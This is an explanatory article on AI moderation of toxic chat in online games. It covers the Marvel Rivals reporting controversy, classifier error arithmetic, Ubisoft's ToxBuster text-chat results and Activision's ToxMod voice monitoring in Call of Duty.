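# Machine-learning moderation of toxic behaviour in online games: errors, privacy and transparency

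## How online games detect and punish abuse

Moderation in online games is the enforcement of a company's rules on how players treat one another. In team games, some players use text or voice chat to insult, threaten or harass others. *Caught in a Vicious Cycle*, a report by ADL, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and other bigotry, found that 86% of the adults aged 18 to 45 in its 2022 survey on online multiplayer games had experienced harassment. Companies long relied on lists of forbidden words and on complaints from players. Many now also use classifiers, which are models trained on labelled examples to score how likely a message or voice clip is to break the rules. A high score can lead to a warning, a mute or a ban, in some games before any employee has looked at the case.

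### The Marvel Rivals dispute

Marvel Rivals is a free team shooter that the Chinese company NetEase released in December 2024. In September 2026 an error during an update removed "Hate Speech" from the reasons players could choose when reporting someone. According to PC Gamer's *Marvel Rivals' creative director addresses hate speech controversy*, slurs then rose sharply in the game and relations between NetEase and its players suffered. The Brazilian site UPnerd (2026) wrote in *Marvel Rivals remove denúncia de discurso de ódio na 10ª temporada* that players now had to report racism, sexism and homophobia under vaguer headings such as "toxic content" or "inappropriate language". The Russian gaming site PlayGround.ru (2026) reported that many content creators called for a boycott and some players wanted NetEase to hire outside consultants. The size of the rise in slurs is hard to establish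 because players would have reported them under the missing category.

Players had complained about unpunished abuse before the error. In *Marvel Rivals Players Call Out Racism, Abuse In The Community*, Bevan described players who said, as early as the game's Season 1.5, that others sent them slurs in text chat without consequence.

On 15 October NetEase announced heavier penalties for toxic chat in *Marvel Rivals*. According to *Marvel Rivals Toughens Penalties for Toxic Chat* (DeFelice, 2026), the company said that it weighs the nature and severity of each verified offence and the player's record, and that severe or repeated offences will bring significantly harsher treatment. It also opened a Moderation Policy page on its speech rules, which cover text and voice. In the same announcement, quoted at length in GamesRadar+'s *Marvel Rivals addresses the game's toxic speech problem*, NetEase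 rejected the excuse that abuse is common in competitive games. In November the game's creative director told players that "we've ramped up our disciplinary measures".

Some players had the opposite complaint. In *Marvel Rivals Has Increased Speech Penalties and Pledges More Moderation*, Kicevski (2026) found players who said that the system can flag swear words even in compliments, and who asked for human review. Kicevski adds that these individual accounts do not measure how often mistakes occur. NetEase's heavier penalties do not detect abuse, so a slur that nobody reports and no scan picks up still goes unpunished, and any innocent player flagged by mistake is punished more severely than before.

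### What counts as toxic behaviour

Toxic behaviour means abuse of other players, such as insults, hate speech, harassment or deliberate sabotage of a match. *I Don't Have Faith in the Developers to Use My Feedback* (Yin, Shen and Xiao, 2026), a study of how players use reporting systems, cites an earlier classification that includes aggressive talk, "hostage holding" (keeping others in a bad situation), sabotage, not trying to win, and cheating. Cheating is a separate matter, though, because a cheater seeks an unfair advantage and may never insult anyone.

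The border between abuse and ordinary play is unclear. Many players consider trash talk, the boasting and mockery that rivals exchange, part of competition. Yin and colleagues cite research in which players had come to see some hostility as so normal that they could mistake friendly remarks for sarcasm. Irony turns praise into insult, as when someone types "nice shot" after a teammate misses. The slang "gg ez", short for "good game, easy", looks harmless to an outsider but is a taunt when the winners send it to the losers. "I'll kill you next round" sounds like a threat, but in a shooter it is usually a remark about the game. Moderation systems often transcribe speech before analysing it, and ADL points out that transcripts lose volume, pitch and emphasis.

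Players can sabotage a match without typing anything, by standing idle, leaving early, or losing on purpose, which players call throwing. NetEase tightened its penalties for all three in *Stricter Penalties for Inactivity, Throwing, and Leaving Matches Early* (2026). One Marvel Rivals player had built a site where others could place bounties on alleged throwers, and NetEase threatened to penalise both throwers and bounty-setters, according to Popverse's *Marvel Rivals strikes back at throwers*. A chat classifier has no messages to score in such cases, so the evidence has to come from movement and match data, where losing on purpose can look much like playing badly.

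Players disagree about what is abusive, so the people who label training examples do too. A classifier's measured error rate therefore depends on whose labels the evaluator treats as correct.

### One insult, from detection to appeal

Suppose a player loses a round and types to a teammate, "uninstall, you worthless idiot". Many games check each message against a list of forbidden words before anyone else sees it. NetEase said in its *Community Management Upgrade Announcement* (2025) that its text filter already blocked most inappropriate content in real time, and it let players add their own muted words. The player's message contains no slur, so suppose it gets through.

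Companies can moderate reactively, acting only after a player files a report, or proactively, scanning chat without waiting for a complaint. Dreamhaven moderates its game Wildgate proactively, using a system named GGWP to review text and voice chat, according to its *Penalties and Appeals in Wildgate*. Marvel Rivals added proactive voice scanning to its player reports in 2025, and an AI product named ToxMod monitors voice chat in Call of Duty.

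Reports have the advantage of coming from someone who was there and took offence. But they arrive after the harm, and the people who file them have mixed motives. Yin and colleagues surveyed 98 players and interviewed 19, and found that players reported both to take quick revenge and to improve the community in the long run. Many doubted that reporting achieved either. Earlier research they cite also describes players who report others without good cause. Scanning doesn't depend on reporters, but it examines the conversations of people whom nobody has accused.

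By either route, the insult may reach a classifier, which gives it a score from 0 to 1, say 0.87. The system flags any message that scores above a threshold the company has chosen. If the threshold is 0.80, the system flags this one.

Companies differ most in whether a person reviews a case before the player is punished. EA, the publisher of many sports and shooting games, automatically transcribes a reported player's voice recording, and its moderators check both the transcript and the recording before they apply a penalty. Riot Games tells players of its shooter Valorant that when its systems discover abusive communication, typed or spoken, the player will automatically receive a chat restriction or a harsher penalty. The esports platform Faceit combines the two approaches with its AI moderator, Minerva. In March 2024 interviews in PC Gamer's *AI is listening*, Faceit's Maria Laura Scuri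 said that Minerva acts alone only on the kinds of violation that it gets right 99% of the time. Human moderators review the rest before any action is taken, and engineers feed their decisions back into the model.

NetEase likewise said in 2025 that its moderators review ambiguous cases and make the final decisions. Such a rule can miss errors because a classifier can be wrong and still produce a high score. If it assigns 0.98 to a friendly "that was fucking brilliant", the case does not look ambiguous, and a human would review it only if the player appealed. This could explain why players ask for human review in a game that already has human reviewers, though NetEase has not described where it draws the line between clear and ambiguous cases.

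The penalty for abuse depends on its severity and on the player's past. In Valorant, chat restrictions last 1, 3, 7, 14 or 365 days, and Riot warns that the steps may not come in order, so a one-day restriction can escalate to a ban from the game for several days. Specialists whom ADL interviewed thought that warnings work better than bans for most players. A banned player can return with a new account, and a newcomer may not have known the rule. One of the specialists, the founder of a technology start-up, estimated that typically under 3% of users produce 30% to 60% of toxic content. The founder has a business interest in the matter, but if the estimate is roughly right, a company gains more from identifying persistent offenders than from punishing every outburst.

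The next step is notification, a message that tells the player about the penalty. An explanation also gives the reason, including the rule the player broke and, in fuller versions, the evidence. Wildgate sends an in-game notice with every penalty. Epic Games goes further in its car-football game, Rocket League. According to its *Voice and Text Reporting in Rocket League*, it sends an email that names the rule and links to a page where the player can review the case and appeal. A human moderator then upholds, lifts or modifies the penalty. Players can appeal each penalty only once.

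### Word filters, classifiers and language models

A word filter compares each message with a list of banned words. It is fast, and its decisions are easy to explain because each one comes from a word on the list. But a misspelling can defeat it, and it cannot tell a friendly curse from a hostile one. The computer scientist Libby Hemphill, quoted by ADL, objects that a system that looks for profanity overlooks hate speech meant to humiliate a group, which can be done in clean language.

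Trained classifiers can use more than single words. People label thousands of messages as violations or acceptable, and training adjusts the model until its scores fit those labels. Engineers can also include context in the input. Scuri told PC Gamer that Minerva considers how other players react, such as whether everybody falls silent after a remark, because swearing alone may be banter. Faceit also trained it to detect players who deliberately block a teammate's movement, one of the few forms of wordless sabotage that is fairly easy to define. A classifier's weakness is its dependence on its training examples, which don't include slang that players coin later. A score such as 0.87 also doesn't explain to players why they were punished.

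A large language model is a general model trained on huge quantities of text to predict the next word. A company can give it the written rules, the message and the preceding chat, and ask whether the message breaks a rule. To change the policy, the company rewrites the instructions instead of labelling a new set of examples. The model can also generate a reason for its answer, but that reason may not reflect how it reached the answer. Each check takes far more computing than a word list or a small classifier, which matters when a game carries millions of messages a day. Companies can combine the tools by running a filter on every message, followed by a classifier, and sending doubtful cases to a language model or a person.

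### Counting the errors

Any tool can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is acceptable behaviour that the system flags as a violation, and a false negative is a violation that the system misses. The table gives invented but plausible results for 1,000 chat messages, 20 of which break the rules.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 16 | 4 (false negatives) | 20 |
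| Acceptable messages | 9 (false positives) | 971 | 980 |
| Total | 25 | 975 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all messages that are violations, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are violations, here 16 of 25, or 64%. Recall is the share of all violations that the system flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The classifier sorts 987 of the 1,000 messages correctly, but a system that never flagged anything would sort 980 correctly.

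Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. With a stricter threshold, the system might flag only 12 messages, 11 of them correctly. Precision rises to 92%, but recall falls to 55%, so nine violations go unpunished. With a looser threshold, it might flag 60 messages, 19 of them violations. Recall rises to 95%, but 41 messages are flagged wrongly. A company under the kind of pressure NetEase faced can respond quickly by lowering the threshold, but it will then punish more innocent players. Only a better classifier or more human review reduces both kinds of error. A company can also set several thresholds, with a low one for sending a case to a moderator and a very high one for an automatic ban.

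Precision depends heavily on how common violations are. If the same classifier runs in a friendlier game, where 20 messages in 10,000 are violations, it still catches 16 of them. But at the same false-positive rate it also flags about 92 acceptable messages, so precision drops to about 15%. Proactive moderation regularly faces this problem because it covers all chat, most of which is harmless. Violations are more common among reported messages, so the same classifier is more precise on them, provided that they are no harder to judge than ordinary ones. They may well be harder, since players are more likely to report a borderline joke than a plain "hello".

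Faceit's 99% figure therefore needs a definition. Scuri spoke of a 1% chance of a false positive, with an appeal to a human for those cases. This could mean that 1% of Minerva's penalties are mistaken, which is a precision of 99%. It could also mean that Minerva flags 1% of acceptable messages. The result would then resemble the table, where 9 of 980 acceptable messages are wrongly flagged and more than a third of all flags are wrong. Scuri also said that the share of departing players who blamed toxicity fell from 30% in 2018 to 20% in 2024. This is evidence about the platform's health, but it doesn't show how many penalties were deserved.

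### Errors, personal data and reasons

Appeals reveal some of a moderation system's false positives, but only those that players contest. False negatives are harder to find, because nobody reviews what the system did not flag. With the figures in the table, a checker would have to read about 244 unflagged messages to find one missed violation. A company that publishes only its number of bans discloses neither precision nor recall. Researchers have measured the error rates of a text classifier on chat from the games Rainbow Six Siege and For Honor.

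Game companies collect recordings of players to moderate voice chat. When a player reports voice chat to EA, the company receives recordings of both the reporter and the accused from the entire round. Bungie may temporarily record players of its shooter Marathon, and it automatically deletes the audio after 35 days unless it has found a violation, according to its *Voice Moderation in Marathon*. Epic keeps a reported clip for 14 days or for as long as the penalty lasts, whichever is longer, and may extend this for an appeal. Deleting recordings early protects privacy but removes evidence a player needs to prove a mistake.

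The Santa Clara Principles, guidelines that civil-society groups and academics launched in 2018, call for online platforms to notify users of a penalty, explain which rule it enforces, and offer a fair appeal. Yin and colleagues use them as a starting point for games, where, unlike on most social media, the two parties to a quarrel may never meet again. Game companies differ in how they explain penalties to players. Epic offers a page for each case, while Netflix's *Games Moderation Appeals* refers players to the original penalty message, because its support staff have no further information and cannot answer questions about individual penalties.

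## Rainbow Six Siege and For Honor: the error rates of a text-chat classifier

ToxBuster is a text-chat classifier that the French publisher Ubisoft built for its online games, beginning with the team shooter Rainbow Six Siege and the sword-fighting game For Honor. *ToxBuster* (Yang, Maricar and colleagues, 2023) introduced the model, and *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat* (Yang, Grenon-Godbout and Rabbany, 2023) tested it more fully. According to Ubisoft's *Large Language Models for Toxicity Detection* (2025), ToxBuster was moderating chat in some of the company's games by July 2025. Ubisoft has changed the model since 2023, so the figures from that year describe an early version, but they cover every step from labelled chat to flagged players.

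### The labelled chat

The researchers collected 95,612 lines of Siege chat from 2021 and 99,371 lines of For Honor chat from 2022, all from regions where players mostly write in English. They favoured matches with a lot of chat or at least one reported player, which gave the labellers more abuse to work with. This also made violations unusually common, at 32% of the Siege lines and 21% of the For Honor lines, and that affects every precision figure in the study.

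Nine annotators labelled the first batch of Siege lines, 30 labelled the second, and 20 labelled the For Honor lines. The researchers recruited them through social media and accepted only adults who had played the game against other people for at least 16 hours in the past year. Half the annotators identified with at least one marginalised group, though the researchers found it hard to recruit women. Three people labelled each line. They could see all the earlier chat in the match, but not what was happening in the game or whether anyone had reported the player. Each annotator highlighted the shortest run of words that broke a rule and assigned it to one of eight categories, such as threats, insults or spam. If there was no majority, the researchers kept the most severe label, so the training labels lean towards harshness in doubtful cases.

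The annotators often disagreed. The researchers measured this with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that compares the agreement observed with the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means people agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agree. Kappa was 0.50 and 0.56 for the two batches of Siege lines and 0.47 for For Honor, so agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. Some of the disagreement was about which category a line belonged to, since annotators told the researchers they found it hard to choose between hate, threats and other offensive text.

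### How the model scores a line

ToxBuster uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and trained on large amounts of ordinary text to predict hidden words. The Ubisoft researchers retrained it on 60% of the labelled lines, adjusted it on another 20% and tested it on the remaining 20%. For each word in a new line, the model estimates the probability of each category, including "non-toxic".

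A typical line in the two games has only three or four words, which is often too little to judge by. So the model also receives earlier chat from the match, up to a total of 512 word pieces, and the software cuts the oldest lines first if there is more. The software labels each word with the player who wrote it, that player's team, and whether the line went to the team or to everyone. The author of the current line is always player 0 on team 0, and the software numbers the other players relative to that author. The model can therefore distinguish a quarrel between two teammates from an exchange between opponents without using account names.

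Yang and colleagues tested how much each kind of information helped the classifier on Siege chat. The figures below are averages over all categories, including non-toxic lines, with larger categories counting for more.

| Information given to the model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The current line only | 77.2% | 77.9% |
| Plus the author's own earlier lines | 79.1% | 79.8% |
| Plus earlier lines from the author's team | 80.5% | 80.1% |
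| Plus earlier lines sent to everyone | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| Plus the other team's private lines | 81.9% | 81.5% |
| All lines the author could see, plus player, team and channel | 83.0% | 83.6% |

Earlier chat added about four percentage points, and information about players and channels added a little over one more. Knowing who wrote each line helped more than knowing the team or the channel. Including the other team's private lines raised precision slightly but lowered recall, perhaps because the player who wrote the line being classified could not have been responding to them. The full model scored no better than the simple one on lines with no earlier chat.

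The model still doesn't receive any events from the game, so the missed shot that turns "nice shot" into an insult never reaches it.

### Errors in each category

The classifier's results differ widely between kinds of abuse, which the averages don't show. This table gives the results for Siege. Its last column shows the recall for each category when the researchers set that category's threshold high enough to reach 90% precision.

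| Category | Labelled lines | Precision | Recall | Recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and harassment | 5,482 | 64% | 56% | 14% |
| Threats | 618 | 32% | 23% | 0.3% |
| Endangering minors | 625 | 38% | 29% | 7% |
| Extremism | 392 | 55% | 41% | 0.5% |
| Scams and advertising | 456 | 57% | 46% | 9% |
| Insults | 8,824 | 59% | 54% | 1.2% |
| Spam | 11,127 | 84% | 78% | 67% |
| Other offensive text | 3,117 | 48% | 44% | 2% |
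| Non-toxic | 64,937 | 88% | 92% | not given |

A line counts as an error here if the model puts it in the wrong category, even if the model correctly treats it as toxic. When the model labels a racist remark as an insult, its recall on hate and its precision on insults both fall. This error matters if a company punishes hate speech more severely than insults. The model did worst on threats, where about two in three of its labels were wrong. The researchers attribute this to the small number of examples and to the very similar words that threats, hate and other offensive text often use.

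The last column shows that high precision comes mostly from spam, meaning repeated phrases or random strings of letters. If the 90% thresholds worked equally well on all the labelled Siege lines, nearly nine in ten of the violations they caught would be spam. A publisher that used them to punish insults automatically would catch only about one insult in 85.

The classifier performed similarly on For Honor, with some exceptions. Recall on insults was higher, at 64%, while recall on spam was only 47%, perhaps because the annotators found far less spam in that game.

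### Comparison with CleanSpeak and Perspective API

The researchers compared ToxBuster with existing tools. CleanSpeak is a commercial filter that looks for listed words and patterns. Perspective API is a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores online comments for toxicity. The researchers counted a line as toxic if Perspective scored it at least 0.7, and they left out the roughly 13% of lines that it rejected as being in an unsupported language.

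In the first paper, Yang and colleagues reported 83% recall for ToxBuster, against 29% for CleanSpeak and 24% for Perspective. But these figures measure different things. ToxBuster's 83% is an average over all categories, including harmless lines, which make up 68% of the Siege data, so a system that flagged nothing would score 68%. CleanSpeak's 29% is the share of toxic lines that it flagged.

The category table allows a fairer comparison. ToxBuster is right about 88% of the lines it labels harmless, and the other 12% are toxic lines it missed. It therefore misses about 7,900 of some 30,600 toxic lines and flags about 74% of them under one category or another, with a precision of about 81%. This estimate is rough because the model scores words while the table counts lines. ToxBuster is still well ahead of CleanSpeak and Perspective in the share of toxic lines it flags and in precision, where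 they scored 67% and 75%.

Part of that lead comes from the test itself, because ToxBuster had been trained on chat from the same game, labelled by the same annotators, and the other tools had not. More than a third of the toxic lines in Siege were spam, which Perspective wasn't built to find. Perspective did far better on comments from news sites, where it found 61% of the toxic ones with 84% precision, but it found only about 1% of the toxic lines in chat from the battle-arena game Dota 2. Since ToxBuster easily outperformed the other tools even without chat history, most of its advantage probably came from training on game chat.

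According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will run until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool.

### From flagged lines to flagged players

In the 2023 study's best-known result, ToxBuster identified 82% of the players reported for toxic chat during one week of Siege, at 90% precision. That week, 5.47% of all players were reported for their chat.

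The 90% precision is measured on lines of chat, and the 82% on players. According to the annotators, nine in ten flagged lines were flagged correctly, but this doesn't mean that nine in ten flagged players deserved a penalty. The 82% is a form of recall that treats player reports as the truth, although reporters have mixed motives and many victims never report anyone. Siege also let players give only one reason for a report at the time, so someone who both insulted and sabotaged a team might appear only under sabotage.

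At the 90% setting, the system also flagged 26% of the players without a chat report. It flagged 29% of all players, and only about 15% of those flagged had a chat report against them.

At 90% precision, the model flags 5.38% of lines, or 53,800 in a million, and 5,380 of those flags are wrong. For a player who writes 500 lines, the chance of at least one wrong flag is 1 − (1 − e)^500, where e is the share of all lines that are wrongly flagged. This assumes that the errors are independent, so that one mistake about a player doesn't make another more likely.

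| Precision setting | Lines flagged | Wrong flags per million lines | Chance of a wrong flag in 500 lines | Chat-reported players flagged | Other players flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.38% | about 5,380 | 93% | 82% | 26% |
| 99% | 2.07% | about 207 | 10% | 51% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 0.81% | about 8 | 0.4% | 41% | 6% |

At the 90% setting, a single flag is weak evidence against a talkative player. Someone who wrote 57 lines would have a 26% chance of at least one wrong flag, so mistakes alone could explain why the system flagged 26% of the players without a chat report. Mistakes couldn't explain the results at the 99.9% setting, where a player would need to write more than 7,000 lines to have a 6% chance of a wrong flag. If that precision holds in ordinary play, the flags at the strictest setting are good evidence that many players break the chat rules without anyone reporting them,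 though much of what they write may be spam.

In practice the errors won't be independent. A player who often uses a phrase that the model misclassifies will collect many flags, while most others collect none. Fewer innocent players than the table implies would then be wrongly flagged, but those few would look like persistent offenders. This weakens a safeguard that Yang and colleagues suggest for players without reports, which is to act only on those with about five flagged lines per match, an estimated 6% of that group. The threshold protects against unrelated mistakes, since five in one match are extremely unlikely, but an innocent player could still reach it by repeating one misclassified phrase.

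ToxBuster's developers wrote that it was unsuitable for fully automated moderation unless people kept updating it, and that it could not replace human moderators.

### How prevalence changes precision

Because violations were so common in the labelled chat, ToxBuster's precision would be lower in ordinary play. A formula shows by how much. Let p be the prevalence, r the recall and q the false positive rate, which is the share of acceptable lines that the model flags. In a large number of lines N, there are pN violations, and the model flags rpN of them. It also flags q(1 − p)N acceptable lines. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives

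precision = rp / (rp + q(1 − p))

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.01. The table shows its precision at four levels of prevalence.

| Prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|
| 32%, as in the labelled Siege chat | 97% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 2.4% | 66% |
| 1% | 45% |

A player who never breaks a rule faces the same risk of a wrong flag in every row, because that risk depends only on the false positive rate. Such a player can expect five wrong flags per 500 lines in any of these games.

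The 2.4% in the table comes from *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (Fuchs, Rupp and colleagues, 2026), which analysed about 20 million messages from 4,452 streams on Twitch, a site where people watch others play. Stream chat differs from chat between players, and Twitch's filters and human moderators had already removed some messages. Still, 2.4% is probably closer to everyday conditions than the 32% in the labelled data. At its ordinary setting, ToxBuster flagged about 8% of the harmless Siege lines and about 74% of the toxic ones. If 2.4% of lines were toxic, its precision at those rates would be about 18%, compared with 81% on the labelled data.

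Other researchers have measured precision this low. *Context-Aware Toxicity Detection in Multiplayer Games* (Schurger-Foy, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) reports precision of 11% to 38% for small classifiers trained on chat from Dota 2 and the shooter Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III. The rarity of toxic chat was only part of the reason. The researchers also had just 100 labelled matches per game for training, and they gave extra weight to toxic examples.

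A precision of 18% or 38% may be acceptable if the flags only decide which lines a moderator reads first, but it is not if each flag leads to a penalty.

### Where the errors come from

Yang and colleagues read 100 of ToxBuster's false positives and 100 of its false negatives. Only 25 of the false positives were clearly harmless. Another 42 contained sexual remarks unrelated to the game, 21 mentioned racial groups in debatable ways, and 12 used racial terms that seemed toxic in context. The model might have been right about these other 75, so its true precision may be higher than the measured one, although the people who judged these cases had also built the model.

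Misspellings, which players can produce on purpose, caused 65 of the false negatives. Another 25 contained implied racism, sexism or ageism, and five were toxic only in context. The last five contained swear words that players had not used to hurt anyone, so the annotators were probably wrong to label them toxic.

Games give ordinary words special meanings. Ubisoft's example is "go to the kitchen", which is a tactical instruction on a map with a kitchen and a sexist insult elsewhere. In World of Tanks, a Tiger is a tank, so "kill that Tiger" is tactical advice. Guragain, Estecha Garitagoitia and colleagues (2026), in *thaulab@EEUCA 2026*, tested classifiers on World of Tanks chat for a research competition. A model already trained to detect toxicity on general websites did much worse than plain BERT, and they concluded that such training hurts performance because it links game terms with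 abuse. Their test can't establish this, because they retrained all of BERT on the game chat but only a small final layer of the other model.

Classifiers can also become less accurate as slang changes. Yang and colleagues tested models on Siege chat using a 100-point measure that combines precision and recall. A model trained on Dota 2 chat from 2017 scored 73, while one trained on Siege chat scored 85. The researchers attribute the gap to both the difference between the games and the passing of time. Models transferred better between recent games. Without extra training, the Siege version of ToxBuster did about as well on For Honor chat as a version trained on it.

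Schurger-Foy and colleagues asked an annotator to mark which toxic messages were toxic only because of what came before them. These made up half of the toxic messages in Dota 2 and 89% in the Call of Duty sample. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the researchers selected Call of Duty matches with a lot of chat.

Their classifiers nevertheless worked better with only the current player's earlier messages than with everyone's. This seems to contradict the ToxBuster results, in which lines from all players helped. The likely reason is the amount of training data. ToxBuster learned from tens of thousands of labelled lines, while Schurger-Foy and colleagues had at most a few thousand per game, too few to learn how several people's messages relate to each other. Call of Duty players also talk by voice, so the written chat was only part of the conversation.

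The same study found that a player's messages from other matches that week helped to predict whether the next one would be toxic. Counting every message from a habitually toxic player as toxic, and every message from the others as acceptable, gave a balanced accuracy of up to 74%, where guessing would give 50%. This could help a company decide whose chat to review first. But if the company based penalties on this method, it would punish habitually toxic players even for harmless remarks.

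**Identity terms.** A classifier can learn to associate a word such as "gay" with abuse if players often use it as an insult. It may then flag players who use the word to describe themselves. Josiane Van Dorpe, a doctoral intern at Ubisoft, tested ToxBuster for this bias. She filled 22 common chat sentence patterns with 46 terms for sexual orientation, religion, origin, age and similar traits, producing 16,008 artificial lines such as "I like gay guys". She then calculated how much each term changed the probability that the model would label a line toxic, and compared that with the term's effect on human judgements.

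ToxBuster flagged terms for some groups more often than terms for others. It also underreacted to some terms, such as "yellow", which people use as a slur against Asians. Human annotators reacted strongly to the word, while the model treated it as harmless. Van Dorpe put terms on a watchlist if the model reacted to them very differently from people and also predicted toxicity poorly on lines containing them. The comparison used few human labels, though. Four Ubisoft participants labelled 1,363 lines, and a second statistical model filled in the labels for the other 91% of lines.

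This bias causes more errors for some players than for others. If a model wrongly flags a word that some players use to describe themselves, those players risk being flagged every time they use it, and the problem won't show up in the average false positive rate for the whole game.

Some errors come from inconsistent labels. The World of Tanks chat in the research competition comes from GameTox, a collection of about 53,000 messages that Naseem, Shiwakoti and colleagues (2025) assembled and labelled. Guragain and colleagues found 340 messages in its training part that had been given more than one label. Because players constantly repeat short messages, these accounted for 7,416 examples, or 17.3% of that part. Annotators labelled "idiot" an insult in 94% of its 101 appearances and harmless in 5%. They labelled "wtf" offensive in 77% of its 208 appearances and harmless in 22%.

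Guragain and colleagues attribute this to context, since the same exclamation can be an attack in one match and a groan in another. Whatever the cause, a model given only the letters "wtf" can match at most 77% of those labels. A measured error rate therefore includes some disagreement between people that a better model could not remove.

### Later models and large language models

Ubisoft later replaced its separate models for each game with a single one. In *Unified Game Moderation*, Yang, Tullo and Rabbany (2025) describe how a marker at the start of the input identifies the game the chat comes from. They report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number that is high only if both are high. On English chat, the BERT version of the unified model scored about 84% when each category was weighted by its size, but only 43% when every category counted equally (the macro F1).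 The scores differ because the model is good at recognising harmless lines, which are the great majority, but much weaker on rare kinds of abuse.

One fluent annotator per language checked a multilingual version of the model on game chat in other languages, and the macro F1 ranged from 19% for Japanese to 59% for German. The researchers note that most of the supposedly Japanese chat wasn't normal Japanese. The unified model identifies on average 50 players per game per day whose behaviour justifies a sanction, but this figure doesn't show how many of the 50 the company got wrong.

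A large language model can work from written rules instead of labelled chat. *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen, 2025) compares this approach with retraining DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on Dota 2 chat.

| | DistilBERT, retrained | GPT-4, instructions only |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 95.4% | 82.9% |
| Recall | 91.8% | 90.6% |
| Time per message | 0.1 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
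| Cost per million messages | $5 | about $1,400 |

The accuracy figures are not conclusive. The researchers tested GPT-4 on only 100 messages, and it found 29 of the 32 toxic ones. They tested DistilBERT on 654 messages, but its accuracy fell from 94% to 80% on a separate sample set. The Dota 2 messages used for retraining were 45% toxic. If the test messages had the same mix, DistilBERT's error rates would give a precision of only about 38% in chat where 2.4% of messages are toxic. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the comparison provides little evidence about the accuracy of current ones. The costs and delays of large models are a reason to reserve them for appeals or doubtful cases, as the researchers recommend.

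Retraining also helps larger models. Pulipaka (2026), in *PSK@EEUCA 2026*, entered the World of Tanks competition with Llama 3.1, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, retrained on the game's chat. His entry came fourth of 35 teams with a macro F1 of 0.62, while GPT-4o-mini, given only instructions, reached 0.41 in his tests. The retrained model still had only 41% precision and 44% recall on hate and harassment. For threats the figures were 30% and 38%, but the test contained just eight threats, so one more or one fewer correct detection would change them considerably.

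One of Pulipaka's systems first decided whether a message was toxic and then chose a category. It scored 0.67 on the data he used for tuning but about 0.47 on the final test. A company that measures its classifier only on its tuning data could badly underestimate its errors in the live game.

Fuchs and colleagues used Phi-4, an open language model from Microsoft, for their Twitch study without retraining it. They gave it Twitch's own definitions of harmful messages and the previous ten seconds of chat. To check its labels, three game researchers judged 100 messages, half of which the model had labelled toxic, without seeing its answers. The average kappa was 0.53 between a person and the model and 0.55 between two people. With this even split, a kappa of 0.53 means that the person and the model agreed on about 77 of the 100 messages.

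So the model agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other. This is a reasonable standard for research on overall patterns but a low one for penalties, because the people disagreed a good deal. The sample was also small. Because it contained a far higher share of toxic messages than ordinary chat does, it can't show how many of the 472,891 messages the model labelled toxic were acceptable. If the model wrongly flagged just 1% of acceptable messages, about two in five of those labels would be mistakes.

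## Call of Duty: AI monitoring of voice chat

Call of Duty is a series of military shooters from the American publisher Activision. Since August 2023, Activision has used ToxMod, made by the Boston start-up Modulate, to monitor players' voice chat during matches. A separate Microsoft product, Community Sift, handles text chat, usernames and clan tags. Ubisoft's researchers published how often their text classifier was wrong, but Activision has mostly published how many players it penalises and how far abuse has fallen. Those figures need careful reading because wrongful mutes count as penalties too.

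### How ToxMod processes speech

ToxMod works in three stages, according to Modulate's *The Impact of AI Voice Moderation on the Call of Duty Player*, a case study of the company's work with Activision. The software first triages live conversations by scanning them for speech that may break the Code of Conduct, Activision's rules on how players treat each other. It then analyses flagged conversations more closely, taking into account slang, tone of voice, cultural references and what the other players said. If a violation still looks very likely, ToxMod escalates the case to Activision for review.

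According to *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games* (Morrier, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2025), ToxMod's models use the speaker's emotion, volume, transcribed words and apparent intention to classify the main type of harm in each clip.

The stages save computing because only a small part of all speech gets the most computationally demanding analysis. They also reduce false positives, since a harmless remark has to pass every stage to reach a moderator, and Modulate gives this as a reason for the design. However, the later stages cannot recover violations that triage misses. If triage picked out 80% of real violations and the closer analysis confirmed 85% of those, ToxMod would find 68% of violations overall.

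Modulate says that ToxMod recognises speech but does not identify speakers or create a voiceprint, which is a biometric record of someone's voice. This limits the personal data the software needs, but it also suggests that ToxMod can't distinguish an account's owner from someone else speaking in the same room.

### Errors peculiar to speech

Voice moderation has a source of error that text moderation lacks, because the software must first work out what the player said. Gunfire, music and overlapping speech make this harder, and speech recognition tends to make more mistakes with accents that are rare in its training recordings. A player with such an accent risks a penalty if the software mishears an ordinary word as a slur, and victims lose protection if it misses a real one. Activision's reports give no error rates by accent, so the size of this problem in Call of Duty is unknown.

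Gaps in language coverage cause a simpler kind of false negative. ToxMod began with English in North America on 30 August 2023. According to Activision's *Anti-Toxicity / Disruptive Behavior Progress Report* of January 2024, the company added Spanish and Portuguese when Modern Warfare III came out in November 2023, and extended voice moderation to every region except Asia. French and German followed with Black Ops 6 in October 2024. In *Player Safety & Positive Play* (November 2025), Activision announced that it would soon add Italian and extend voice moderation to Australia and New Zealand. Text moderation had covered 20 languages since August 2024, so Activision's systems could detect an insult in Polish if a player typed it but not if they said it.

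Speech in an unsupported language can also cause false positives. The common Mandarin filler word *nèige* sounds much like an English racial slur, and a system designed for English could mistake it for the slur unless it first identifies the player's language.

Tone of voice conveys some of the information that a transcript loses, and it may help ToxMod detect that "nice shot" is sarcastic. But tone is ambiguous evidence in a shooter, where players shout from excitement and can deliver a vicious insult calmly.

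### Which penalties a person decides

Modulate says ToxMod prioritises cases for Activision's human moderators. TechSpot reported that ToxMod can't ban anyone on its own, and that Activision decides whether to warn or mute a player and bans players only after repeated offences.

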